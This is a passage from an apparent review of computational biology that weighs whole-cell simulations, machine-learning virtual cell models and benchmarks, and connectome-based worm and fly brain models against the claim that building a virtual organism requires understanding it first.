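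The team also didn't know how syn3A moves its two chromosomes apart, because the cell lacks the systems that do this in better-known bacteria. The simulated chromosomes didn't separate on their own, so the programmers added a force of about 12 piconewtons, which Maytin and colleagues call fictitious, to push them apart. This allowed the simulated cell to divide, but it doesn't explain how the real cell separates its chromosomes.

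The main results all concern normal cells. A model can reproduce a normal cell well and still be wrong about what happens when someone deletes a gene or changes the food supply, and mechanistic understanding requires getting those cases right. Researchers have tested earlier whole-cell models more thoroughly on such changes.

### From Mycoplasma to E. coli and yeast

Karr and colleagues, in Markus Covert's laboratory at Stanford, published the first whole-cell model in 2012. They chose *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a human parasite with 525 genes, and collected more than 1,900 measured values from over 900 publications. They divided the cell's work into 28 smaller models, ran each for one second of cell time, let them update a shared list of the cell's contents, and repeated this until the cell divided. The model had no detailed spatial layout. For metabolism it used flux balance analysis, which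 assumes that the amounts of most substances hold steady and then finds the reaction rates that allow the most growth. This method avoids measuring the speed of every enzyme, but it assumes that the cell grows as fast as it can.

The model correctly predicted whether the bacterium could survive without a given gene about 79% of the time. In 2013 Sanghvi and colleagues compared its predicted growth rates with new measurements of strains that each had one disrupted gene. Where the two disagreed, they used the model to identify which of its enzyme speeds were probably wrong and to estimate the correct values. Laboratory measurements then supported the new values.

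Covert's group next modeled *E. coli* (Macklin et al., 2020), including 1,214 genes, or 43% of those with well-established functions. When they combined decades of measurements from many laboratories, the simulated cell could not grow as fast as a real one because the ribosomes and RNA polymerases described in the data could not make enough protein and RNA. Some of the published values therefore had to be wrong or incomplete. The simulations also showed that a cell can survive part of its cycle without any copies of some essential proteins. The model's predictions of how long certain proteins last agreed well with the team's experiments.

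Later versions added more behaviour. Ahn-Horst and colleagues (2022) included ppGpp, a signalling molecule that the bacterium uses to adjust its growth to the available food. Choi and Covert (2023) found that enzymes that prepare amino acids for the ribosome work too slowly in test tubes to keep a cell growing, so they must work faster in living cells. *The Race for the Digital Twin* (2025), a blog survey of the field, describes two further projects. In one, researchers put thousands of simulated cells into a shared space to study how cells in a colony differ in their response to antibiotics. The other examined operons, groups of neighbouring genes that the cell copies into a single RNA. When the genes are rarely active, this arrangement makes the cell more likely to have all the proteins it needs together, and when they are very active, it keeps the proteins in the right proportions.

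The survey still gives the model's coverage as just over 43% of characterised genes. If no newer version has raised that figure, the *E. coli* model in late 2026 covers a little over a quarter of the bacterium's protein-coding genes. It can follow cells through repeated divisions, alone or in colonies, but it treats the inside of each cell as well mixed, and nobody has simulated *E. coli* through a cell cycle in the spatial detail of the syn3A model. Even among well-characterised genes, more than half are missing, because someone has to work out the equations and find the parameter values for each process.

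Yeast is even harder to simulate, with about 6,000 genes and a nucleus. Ye and colleagues (2020) built WM_S288C, a whole-cell model of the laboratory strain S288C that includes 26 cellular processes and links 1,140 essential genes to their effects on the cell. The group that simulated syn3A has begun to apply its spatial methods to yeast, but so far only to one pathway. *Spatial Heterogeneity Alters the Dynamics of the Yeast Galactose Switch* (Wu, Spindler and colleagues, 2025) simulates how the cell turns on the genes for digesting the sugar galactose.

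### Thirteen free parameters or three

*Plenty of Room* says that to create a virtual cell, "you need to understand it completely." The syn3A model is a counterexample, because it includes placeholders and a fictitious force. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating is not always understanding*, argue that researchers can have a working simulation of a cell and still learn little about why the cell behaves as it does. Their "understanding" means much the same as "mechanistic understanding" in this report.

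Their main concern is with free parameters, the numbers in a model that independent measurement hasn't fixed and that modellers have to fit or assume. Suppose a cell makes a protein at a constant rate p and breaks down a fraction b of it each minute. The amount x changes as

dx/dt = p − bx

and settles at x = p/b. If a biologist counts 1,000 copies, the model fits with p = 100 and b = 0.1, but it fits just as well with p = 10 and b = 0.01. Counting more carefully won't settle it, because the count depends only on the ratio. The biologist needs a different measurement, such as how fast the protein disappears after its production stops, which gives b directly. A model is identifiable if the available measurements are enough to pin its parameters down.

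Gelens and colleagues show how quickly this problem grows with a real example, the cell cycle in frog embryos. The cells divide about every 40 minutes because the activity of a protein complex called cyclin B–Cdk1 rises and falls. High activity sends the cell into division, but it also switches on APC/C, which marks cyclin B for destruction, so the activity falls and the cycle starts again. In outline, the amount of the complex, C, follows

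dC/dt = s − dAC

where s is the rate at which the cell makes cyclin B, A is the activity of APC/C, and d sets how fast cyclin B disappears when APC/C is active. Three more proteins help make APC/C behave like a switch that flips between low and high activity.

The detailed version of the model represents the reactions among all these proteins and has 13 free parameters. The simple version replaces the three extra proteins with an S-shaped curve for how APC/C responds to cyclin B–Cdk1. Biologists had measured this curve in separate experiments, so the simple version has only 3 free parameters. Both versions produce realistic 40-minute cycles.

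The team then tested how tightly the 40-minute period constrains s and d. They scanned a wide range of values for both and checked which pairs could give a period between 39 and 41 minutes. For the detailed model, they counted a pair as possible if at least one of the random settings they tried for the other 11 parameters gave a period in that range. About 85% of the scanned space passed, so someone who trusted this model would learn almost nothing from the period about how fast a frog embryo makes or destroys cyclin B. With the simple model, only about 2% passed, so the same measurement ruled out nearly all the pairs.

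The simple model has the benefit of an extra experiment, which could make the comparison unfair. Gelens and colleagues argue that giving the detailed model the same curve would not help much. The curve is built into the simple model, but in the detailed one it results from 11 parameters acting together, and many combinations of them produce nearly the same curve. Their argument is convincing on that point, but the 85% also depends on how widely the team let the 11 parameters vary. A laboratory that had measured several of them would get a lower figure. The 85% therefore illustrates the problem but isn't an estimate of how badly it affects any particular whole-cell model.

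Whole-cell models have thousands of parameters, many of them from related organisms under different conditions. The models must also match many kinds of measurement, but Gelens and colleagues think the number of measurements grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. A model that gets the doubling time right shows that its mechanisms could be the real ones, but quite different mechanisms might have given the same result.

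A model with this weakness can still predict well. In most models of this type, a few combinations of parameters strongly affect the results, and the rest can change enormously without much effect. Modellers often welcome this, because they can forecast what a cell will do without measuring every rate. Gelens and colleagues agree about forecasting, but argue that if most of the parameters hardly affect the result, a correct result is no evidence that those parameters are right.

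They don't object to large models as such. Researchers have simulated hundreds of thousands of protein filaments and the motor proteins that pull on them, using a few rules and numbers measurable on single molecules. With so few parameters, researchers can try the whole range of values and see which make the filaments form a star and which make them form a ring.

Gelens and colleagues also don't think whole-cell models are bound to fail. They call their claim "contingent, not principled", saying the models are young and nobody has yet analysed them thoroughly enough. They credit the models with exposing gaps and contradictions in the data, as the *E. coli* model did. They want modellers to simplify a working model step by step, check which behaviours survive, and find the parameter values at which its behaviour changes.

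This criticism of the models also weakens the premise that building has to wait for understanding. If Gelens and colleagues are right, researchers have already made something that behaves much like a living cell without fully understanding why. A defender of the premise can answer that the researchers needed a great deal of biological knowledge, and Gelens and colleagues agree. But most of that knowledge concerned individual reactions and processes, and the researchers did not first need an explanation of the whole cell.

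### Taking the model apart

The practical difficulty is computing time. Trying every combination of three values for each of just ten parameters would take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 simulations. At about 250 GPU-hours each, they would need nearly 15 million GPU-hours, about a thousand times as many as the simulations of the 50 syn3A cells used.

In May 2026, three months before Gelens and colleagues published their criticism, Maytin and colleagues found a method that needed less computation. They wanted to know why the simulated chromosomes would not separate without the fictitious force. They kept the detailed chromosome, replaced metabolism and gene expression with simple growth curves, and varied only three properties of the SMC complexes that pull DNA into loops: the number of complexes per chromosome (N), their speed along the DNA (v) and the time each stays attached (τ). Three values for each gave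 27 combinations to try.

The result depended mainly on a single quantity, which they call loop coverage:

Nvτ/L

where L is the length of the chromosome. It is roughly the share of the chromosome that the complexes pull into loops. Above a value of about 1, the chromosomes usually separated with no added force. In the whole-cell model, each complex had let go after only four seconds, because that was how often the chromosome simulation exchanged data with the rest. With 50 complexes moving at 500 base pairs a second, the loop coverage was

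50 × 500 × 4 / 543,379 = 0.18

which is far too low. The team had needed the fictitious force largely because of a choice they had made in the software. In *E. coli*, similar complexes stay attached for about a minute.

This is close to what Gelens and colleagues ask for. The researchers simplified a large model, found the quantity that matters most, and explained a failure. They also had a dividing cell before they had a likely explanation for one step of its division, and they used the cell to find that explanation. The prerequisite claim would not lead us to expect this order. Sanghvi's corrected enzyme speeds are an earlier example of biologists using a whole-cell model to learn something they could then check.

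The explanation isn't settled. One combination with a loop coverage of 1.29 failed and another with 0.92 worked, so the three properties matter separately to some extent. In many bacteria, SMC complexes move about as fast as the machinery that copies DNA. In syn3A that would be 100 base pairs a second, but the simulated chromosomes did not separate in time at that speed. The complexes also had to stay attached for 2,500 seconds for the model to match experimental maps of which parts of the chromosome touch, and Maytin and colleagues consider that value unrealistic.

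The simulated DNA also bunches up and pushes ribosomes towards the edge of the cell, whereas images of real cells show DNA and ribosomes spread fairly evenly. Maytin and colleagues suspect this happens because the model lacks the electrical repulsion between stretches of DNA. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* describes a separate simulation that started with only DNA and 503 ribosomes, without electric charge, to see whether the observed arrangement would last. The paper attributes the arrangement to positively charged proteins. The two explanations differ in detail, but both involve electric charge, which the models had left out and whose role biologists can test in real cells.

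## Predicting cells with machine learning instead of mechanism

A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, some forty times as many as the minimal cell, and nobody has the measurements to simulate it reaction by reaction. Some researchers instead train neural networks on experimental results. These learned cell models, often called AI virtual cells, predict how a cell will respond to a change without representing the chemical steps in between.

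### What goes in and what comes out

Most of these models predict how a perturbation, such as silencing a gene or adding a drug, would change a cell's gene activity. Biologists measure gene activity by counting the RNA copies a cell has made of each gene. The model takes in the gene activity of an undisturbed cell and a perturbation, and outputs the gene activity expected afterwards.

Much of the training data comes from a type of experiment called Perturb-seq. Researchers silence different genes in different cells, often with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), in which a protein sits on a gene and hinders the cell from copying it into RNA. They then read the RNA in each cell, along with a tag that shows which gene they silenced there. *OCOO-T* (2026), which presents one such model, writes each training example as

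(x_c, x_p, p, c, b)

Here x_c lists the activity of every gene in an undisturbed cell, x_p lists the same for a perturbed cell, p is the perturbation and c is the type of cell. The last item, b, is the experimental batch, which matters because results vary a little from one laboratory run to the next. In the simplest kind of training, the computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, until the average of

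‖f_θ(x_c, p, c) − x_p‖²

is as small as it can make it, where f_θ is the model's prediction. No enzyme or reaction rate appears anywhere in this formula. Reading a cell's RNA also destroys the cell, so x_c and x_p have to come from different cells, and the model learns how one population differs from another.

A typical learned model predicts a single snapshot of RNA, a much narrower target than the whole cell cycle of the simulated JCVI-syn3A, which grows and divides. Most of the work concerns human cells, so we can learn little about bacteria or worms from these models. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, a roadmap for the field, lists among the field's main limitations that the data are short-term, mostly about RNA, and from few cell lines (populations that laboratories keep growing indefinitely). The models matter for the prerequisite claim because they test whether people can predict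 a living system without knowing how it works.

### The 2025 contest

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, runs an annual contest called the Virtual Cell Challenge. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the first contest used about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells in which Arc had silenced 300 genes, one per cell. Contestants received the results for some of the genes and had to predict the rest. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

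Arc scored them in three ways. Mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and measured activity across all genes. The discrimination score measures whether the prediction for a silenced gene is closer to that gene's true result than to the results for other genes. Some genes really became more or less active, and the third score depends on how many of them the model identified.

Arc compared every entry with a simple baseline, which predicts that silencing any gene will have the average effect seen in the training data. Almost all the entries had a larger mean absolute error than this baseline. An average is hard to beat because it avoids extreme predictions. Suppose that one silencing in ten raises the activity of some gene by 1 and the other nine have no effect on it. Predicting the average, 0.1, every time gives a total error of 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8. A model that correctly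 predicts the rise, but also predicts a rise of 1 for two of the others, has a total error of 2. Its error is larger even though it narrows the ten silencings down to three, which the average can't do.

The scoring rules then made matters worse, as one contestant explains. According to LaPierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, an entry that did worse than the baseline on a measure simply got zero for it. If e is the entry's error and e₀ the baseline's, the score was in effect

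max(0, 1 − e/e₀)

so a team that could not beat the average lost nothing by making its errors enormous. The discrimination score even rewarded exaggeration. In LaPierre's example, silencing one gene raises the activity of gene G by 1, while silencing another raises it by 0.1. If a model predicts x for the first, its prediction is closer to the right answer than to the wrong one by

|x − 0.1| − |x − 1|

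which is 0.9 for the perfect prediction, x = 1, and still 0.9 for the absurd prediction x = 10. For a cautious x = 0.55 it is zero. Most of the top teams inflated their predictions accordingly. The winner's mean absolute error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and that was the lowest in the top ten.

The winning team, from the company BioMap Research, combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, such as how often each gene changed in the training data. Its members told Arc that purely AI-based approaches "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines". The third-placed team used a statistical method that combined average results from other cell lines. LaPierre used kernel ridge regression, a technique much older than deep learning, and came 38th overall but first on how well the predictions correlated with the data. His method relied on the idea that if silencing gene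 A and silencing gene B have similar effects in other cells, they will probably have similar effects in these cells too. He suspects, though he says he can't prove it, that the deep-learning models mostly learn the same thing less directly.

Deep learning did have one clear success. The Arc Institute saw that teams were ignoring mean absolute error, so it added a prize for doing well across seven measures. A team from Altos Labs won it with a neural network pretrained on about 7 million cells. Arc also reports significant improvements in telling perturbations apart and in finding the genes that change.

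### Simple baselines outside the contest

Simple methods also did well in independent tests, so the contest's odd scoring can't be the whole reason they did so well there. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately crude methods. Five of the seven were foundation models, which are trained on data from a very large number of cells before being adapted to a particular task.

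One test used human cancer cells in which researchers had made either one gene or a pair of genes more active. The models trained on all 100 single genes and half of the 124 pairs, then predicted the other half. The crude method just added the two separate effects:

predicted activity = (activity with A) + (activity with B) − (normal activity)

If boosting A raises a gene's expression from 2 to 3 on a logarithmic scale, and boosting B raises it from 2 to 2.5, the prediction for boosting both is 3 + 2.5 − 2 = 3.5. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this simple sum did.

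Adding the effects of two genes can never predict an interaction, in which the genes do something together that they don't do separately. The team found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 possible cases, and predicting them would have been the best evidence that the models had learned some biology. But none of the models identified them more reliably than a baseline that predicts no change at all. For most genes, the predictions of three foundation models barely differed from one perturbation to the next.

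The team also tested predictions for single genes whose perturbations were not in the training data. Again, no deep-learning model consistently beat the average or a simple linear model. The method that consistently did best was a linear model already trained on perturbations in a different cell line. Training on millions of undisturbed cells helped only a little. This suggests that part of the problem was the data, since data from undisturbed cells contain few examples of how cells respond to interference.

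Ahlmann-Eltze's team asked the models' developers to review its code, which makes simple misuse of the models less likely. But it used only four datasets, all from cell lines that may be unusual because they come from cancers or have adapted to the laboratory. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 25 datasets, using 24 measures of success. PerturbNet was better than the other models at finding which genes change when new single genes or new combinations are perturbed. No model could consistently apply what it had learned to new types of cell.

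Li and colleagues also show that a high correlation between predicted and measured gene activity can be misleading. The correlation was above 0.95 on most datasets, but it was highest when the perturbation did very little, because a model that predicts an unchanged cell is then almost right. Other researchers have looked for fairer measures, and on some of these the foundation models do beat simple methods. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that the question is still open.

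### Six cell lines that no model had seen perturbed

For its second contest, Arc chose the task that Li and colleagues had found hardest. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that contestants had to predict the effects of silencing genes in six cell lines without any perturbation data from those lines. They got the gene activity of undisturbed cells and a list of genes, and could train on any other data they liked. Three of the lines were for practice, with a public leaderboard, and the other three decided the winners. Arc now scored predictions on six measures. It made the task harder because many of the cells that matter in medicine, such as rare cell types or diseased cells that die outside the body, are difficult or impossible to experiment on directly.

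Arc announced the results in November 2026. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the scores. The DNA-sequencing company Illumina won with 0.4399, followed by two independent researchers calling themselves FlowState with 0.3348 and a team from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics with 0.3263. We can't tell from these scores whether the field improved on 2025, because both the task and the scoring had changed.

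The leading teams whose methods are public all started from experimental data. They looked up what silencing a gene had done in other cells, then adjusted that result for the new cell line. They could do this because 277 of the 300 genes in the final test already appeared in public data from one widely used cell line. Xaira Therapeutics says its foundation model has 4.9 billion parameters, but its team still combined the model's output with data from earlier experiments and corrected the result statistically. FlowState used no ready-made foundation model and spent much of its effort making 222 public datasets comparable, since laboratories use different methods and even different names for the same genes.

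In its press release, Illumina credits its win to a new algorithm and its own perturbation data from more than 200 cell lines, and claims "highly accurate predictions". Arc's analysis of the contest, as DeepTech深科技 reports it, is much less flattering. In the practice cell lines, silencing a gene typically caused a clear change in 22 to 44 other genes, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if those included all the right genes, several hundred others would be wrong.

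Arc also found that the models predicted overly similar responses in different cell lines. It took the ten best models on the practice lines and compared the effects of silencing the same gene in different cell lines. The similarity was 0.55 in the real cells but between 0.77 and 0.89 in the predictions. The models had learned the responses that cells share but largely missed those specific to each line. Scores also fell on a brain-tumour line, U-87MG, in which silencing a gene typically affected 102 others. David Burke, one of Arc's advisers, said the models so far add little to what a researcher could learn by looking up a measurement from another cell line.

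### CellGemma and a test in the laboratory

In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a model that it says does better. Google DeepMind's *CellGemma* reports that the model learned from more than 564 million cell states and was the only one in the company's study to beat the average response on all 32 tests. These are the developer's claims about its own model, and the tests are not those of the Arc contest.

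CellGemma adapts Gemma, Google's family of open language models. It represents a cell as a "sentence" in which each word is an active gene, and it predicts only how the response will differ from the average one. This should help with the problem Arc had found, since the model doesn't use its capacity to predict stress responses that look the same whatever the treatment. But the model is also given biological knowledge that people had to discover first, including the structure of each drug and a map of which proteins interact with the target, so it doesn't work from raw data alone.

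The company and its academic partners then used the model to choose drugs to test on tumour cells. Doctors treat some blood cancers with CAR T cells, which are immune cells altered to attack any cell displaying a particular protein. Tumour cells that display too little of the protein escape. The researchers ran more than a million simulated treatments, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs, to find drugs that would make tumour cells display more of a protein called GPNMB. Several of the drugs they chose worked in thyroid cancer cells. Treating tumour cells with such a drug allowed CAR T cells to eliminate cells that had previously survived them.

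This is better evidence of usefulness than a benchmark score, because the result came from real cells. But we can't judge how much the model contributed without knowing how many of the chosen drugs failed and how well an expert's choices would have done, and the announcement gives neither figure.

### Whether prediction or understanding comes first

The contests support a modest point against the prerequisite claim. People have improved their predictions of what cells do, at least on some measures, with models that contain no account of how cells do it. So predicting a living system doesn't always require a mechanistic understanding of it. AlphaFold, an earlier and better-known example from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it. Arc hopes for a similar breakthrough with cells. LaPierre points out that protein researchers had a well-defined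 goal from the start, whereas it isn't clear what a virtual cell should predict or how anyone would use the predictions.

A sceptic can reply that the models fail where understanding would help. They predict well when a new cell responds like the cells they were trained on, and badly when it responds in its own way. Valence Labs' *Virtual Cells* makes the positive case that correct explanations let a model generalise beyond its training data. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) proposes testing this by building two models that are identical except that one has to obey known biochemical rules, and comparing how well they predict the effects of new drugs and genetic changes.

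If the model with the rules won easily, we would have a good reason to put more biochemistry into cell models, but we would learn very little about AGI. An AI system can match people across most cognitive tasks without predicting how thousands of genes will respond in an unfamiliar cell line, because people can't do that either. For the same reason, an excellent cell model would not show that AGI was close.

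Researchers are already using AI to study cells that they don't understand, whereas the prerequisite claim puts understanding the biology before capable AI. CellGemma was built from a language model, and nobody needed a theory of the cell to build that model. If AI systems keep improving, they might help biologists work out what the unexplained genes of *E. coli* do, and advanced AI could make a full understanding of simple organisms possible.

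That is still a forecast, and the present evidence for it is thin. CellGemma is a specialised tool, and scientists have always built tools before understanding what they would see with them. A defender of the prerequisite claim can accept that specialised AI can come before an understanding of the biology and still insist that general AI can't. Correct predictions also don't explain the mechanism. The researchers learned that certain drugs raise GPNMB, but they would need further work to establish how, and the model's reasoning is hard to inspect, as it is in language models generally. Experiments on the model are at least far easier to run than experiments on cells, as those million simulated treatments show. People who know the biology still have to check the results, as they had to with the neural network's guesses about unexplained *E. coli* proteins.

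## Worms and flies: what a wiring diagram does and does not explain

The 1986 connectome of the worm *C. elegans* is a map of its neurons and the synapses that join them. It has helped explain several behaviours, but a working model of the whole animal needs many numbers that the map doesn't contain.

### What the 1986 map left out

Sydney Brenner's group in Cambridge cut worms into very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from one slice to the next. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) reports that the first map took a decade, whereas by 2021 researchers had completed eight worm connectomes in two years.

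Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes an early success. A worm wriggles backward when something touches its head and forward when something touches its tail. Martin Chalfie, then in Brenner's laboratory, used the map to predict which neurons between the touch sensors and the muscles control each movement. He confirmed his predictions by killing those neurons with a laser. This explains the mechanism of one behaviour, much like the account of how *E. coli* finds food.

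To simulate the whole nervous system, a modeller needs an equation for every neuron. In a simple version, the voltage V_i of neuron i changes as

τ_i dV_i/dt = −V_i + Σ_j s_ij g_ij n_ij f_j(V_j) + I_i

Here n_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, g_ij is the strength of each synapse, and s_ij is +1 if they excite neuron i and −1 if they inhibit it. The function f_j describes how much chemical signal neuron j releases at a given voltage, τ_i is how slowly neuron i responds, and I_i is input from the senses. The 1986 map supplied only n_ij. Even if each neuron either excited all its partners or inhibited all of them, there would be 2³⁰², or about 8 × 10⁹⁰, ways to assign the signs.

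Biologists have since identified the neurotransmitters that most worm neurons release, which lets modellers guess whether many of the connections are excitatory or inhibitory. These guesses can be wrong, because the same chemical can have opposite effects on different cells. For example, the odour-sensing neuron AWC releases glutamate, which excites one of its partners and inhibits another.

The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung described further difficulties in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book extract published by Scientific American. The worm's 302 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons may need its own f and τ. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, the sharp electrical pulses that simple neuron models assume. Seung also wrote that worm neurons were harder to record from than mouse or human ones.

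He thought a human brain might be easier in this respect, because it has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so a modeller could reuse one description for many cells. If he is right, the difficulty of simulating a nervous system doesn't simply grow with its size. A human brain would still need much more mapping, and nobody has a human connectome to test his idea on.

Some signals don't appear in the equation. Neurotransmitters can leak out of a synapse and affect neurons with no direct connection to it. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, change how whole groups of neurons behave. Eve Marder and others studied neuromodulators in a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. One part of the circuit produces the rhythm that squeezes the exit of the stomach, and another produces the rhythm that grinds food. When certain neuromodulators are present,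 a neuron can switch from one rhythm to the other, though the wiring stays the same.

In 2023 Randi and colleagues at Princeton used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how other neurons in the head responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on anatomy, and some signals travelled through chemicals released outside the synapses.

Neuroscientists have disagreed about how useful the map was. In a debate at Columbia University, Anthony Movshon said that the worm's connectome "by itself has not explained anything." Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the worm for over two decades, replied that her group consulted the wiring diagram for every experiment. Both could be right, since Chalfie needed the map to choose which neurons to kill but also needed to kill them with the laser to find out what they did.

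### Nearly thirty years of simulated worms

The newsletter *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* traces attempts to simulate the worm to the University of Oregon around 1997, followed by groups at Sony and Hiroshima University. It also cites David Dalrymple, who planned his own worm simulation and said he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020.

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project that volunteers and academics started in 2011. Its members built a physics simulation of the worm's body, its muscles and the surrounding fluid. They also wrote software that generates models of the nervous system at different levels of detail. Programmers can make the simulated body crawl or swim by sending waves of contraction along its muscles, but OpenWorm has not produced a simulated nervous system that makes the body behave like a living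 worm. The project's main achievement so far is a set of tools that other researchers can use.

In 2024 Zhao and colleagues in Beijing went further and connected a model of the worm's brain to a simulated body and environment. They gave each modelled neuron a realistic shape and adjusted the unknown connection strengths until the correlations between the neurons' activity roughly matched those recorded in living worms. The simulated worm sensed an attractive substance and moved towards it in a zigzag, as real worms do.

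The newsletter's author, who spent thousands of hours watching worms as a graduate student, found this disappointing. The model has 136 of the 302 neurons, can only zigzag forward, and doesn't learn. Real worms sleep, remember what has made them sick, and form towers from which they can hitch a ride on an insect. Even genetically identical worms differ; some are faster or sleepier than others. An emulation would have to reproduce one individual. The Beijing model is a partial simulation of worms in general, so it doesn't settle whether the remaining problem is missing data or a deeper mistake about how to model a nervous system.

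### Two models of the fly brain

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. A fly brain has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet models based on its wiring have made better predictions. The modellers had the advantage of software that can estimate which neurotransmitter a fly neuron releases from its appearance in microscope images, and of flies bred so that biologists can switch particular types of neuron on or off.

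Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of these neurons with a very simple rule. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires a spike when the total reaches a threshold. A spike in neuron j then pushes neuron i by

s_j n_ij W

where s_j is +1 or −1 depending on the neurotransmitter, n_ij is the number of synapses, and W is the effect of a single synapse. W is the model's only free parameter. The other numbers came from the connectome, from measurements or from earlier models, and every neuron has the same threshold and leak.

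The team mainly studied how a hungry fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons triggered MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, in every run. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

In a harder test, researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

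| Prediction for MN9 | Flies lifted the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 10 | 1 |
| Stays silent | 4 | 91 |

The model was right in 101 of 106 cases, or 95%. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported 95% accuracy for the fly's motor behaviour in general, probably based on this result, but the test covered only one movement. Always predicting "stays silent" would have been right 87% of the time, so the better evidence is that the model found 10 of the 14 types that lift the proboscis, with only one false alarm.

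The model's mistakes are also informative. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom silences a second neuron, which normally holds back a third that drives the movement. In the model, every neuron is silent until something activates it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. When the team blocked a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, a kind of signalling molecule, the effect resembled silencing Usnea. Neither the fly's wiring diagram nor the worm's shows these signals.

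The model also worked for a second behaviour, a fly cleaning its antennae with its forelegs. When simulating touch-sensitive neurons firing on the antennae, the model predicted activity in the small set of neurons that make up the known grooming circuit.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took a different approach to the missing numbers. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The same local wiring repeats 721 times across the eye, so they assumed that all neurons of one type behave alike. This left 734 free parameters, instead of the well over a million needed to give every possible connection its own value.

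They set those parameters by training the network to detect motion, as the fly's circuit does. The network received video sequences, and a small second network used its activity to estimate how everything in the scene was moving. The second network received activity from only one moment at a time, so it couldn't detect motion unless the fly network had already compared past and present input. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the error in these estimates. The researchers didn't give the model any recordings of neural activity.

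The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, then compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond mainly when a spot gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Taken together, the models gave the right preference for all 32 cell types in which biologists had measured it. They also identified T4 and T5, two well-known groups of cells, as responding to motion in particular directions.

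Both the wiring and the training mattered. With the real wiring but random parameters, the model still predicted which cells prefer light or dark, but it predicted direction poorly. With training but only a rough account of which cell types connect, it predicted neural activity poorly. The researchers needed to know what the circuit was for, which is close to Chomsky's advice to begin with the task an animal performs. They knew this because biologists had studied motion detection for decades. For most of the fly's brain, nobody can state the task so precisely.

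The visual model fits Seung's expectation about neuron types. It has about 700 neurons of each type on average, whereas the worm has about three. One learned number can therefore describe hundreds of fly neurons, and researchers have far more recordings to check it against. But both fly models cover only a few behaviours, and neither represents hunger, learning or other changes of state.

### The fly that looked for bananas

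In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking to a piece of banana, stopping to groom and then eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body. Sugar or virtual dust activates sensory neurons in the brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, including a pair for steering, one for forward speed, and MN9 for feeding. It passes these signals to the body and repeats the cycle.

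Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs by turning a signal from the brain model, such as "walk faster", into steps. A living fly does this with roughly 15,000 neurons in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and Eon's model includes none of them. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a newer map that suggests this omission matters, because many local circuits share much of the control of behaviour. Eon's team also chose some links between brain and body by hand, and the flickering visual system in the video had little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour.

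The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a few rules would have produced much the same video: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The body's controllers could already do all three, so the video can't show whether the connectome contributed anything important. Kenneth Hayworth, who had privately advised Eon, said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. Philip Shiu, the brain model's lead author and now Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly."

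Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem in *The digital sphinx* by giving a virtual fly's body the simulated brain of a worm, an animal with no legs. They fed signals from the fly's joints at random into the 82 sensory neurons of the worm connectome. Then they trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The virtual fly walked much like a real one.

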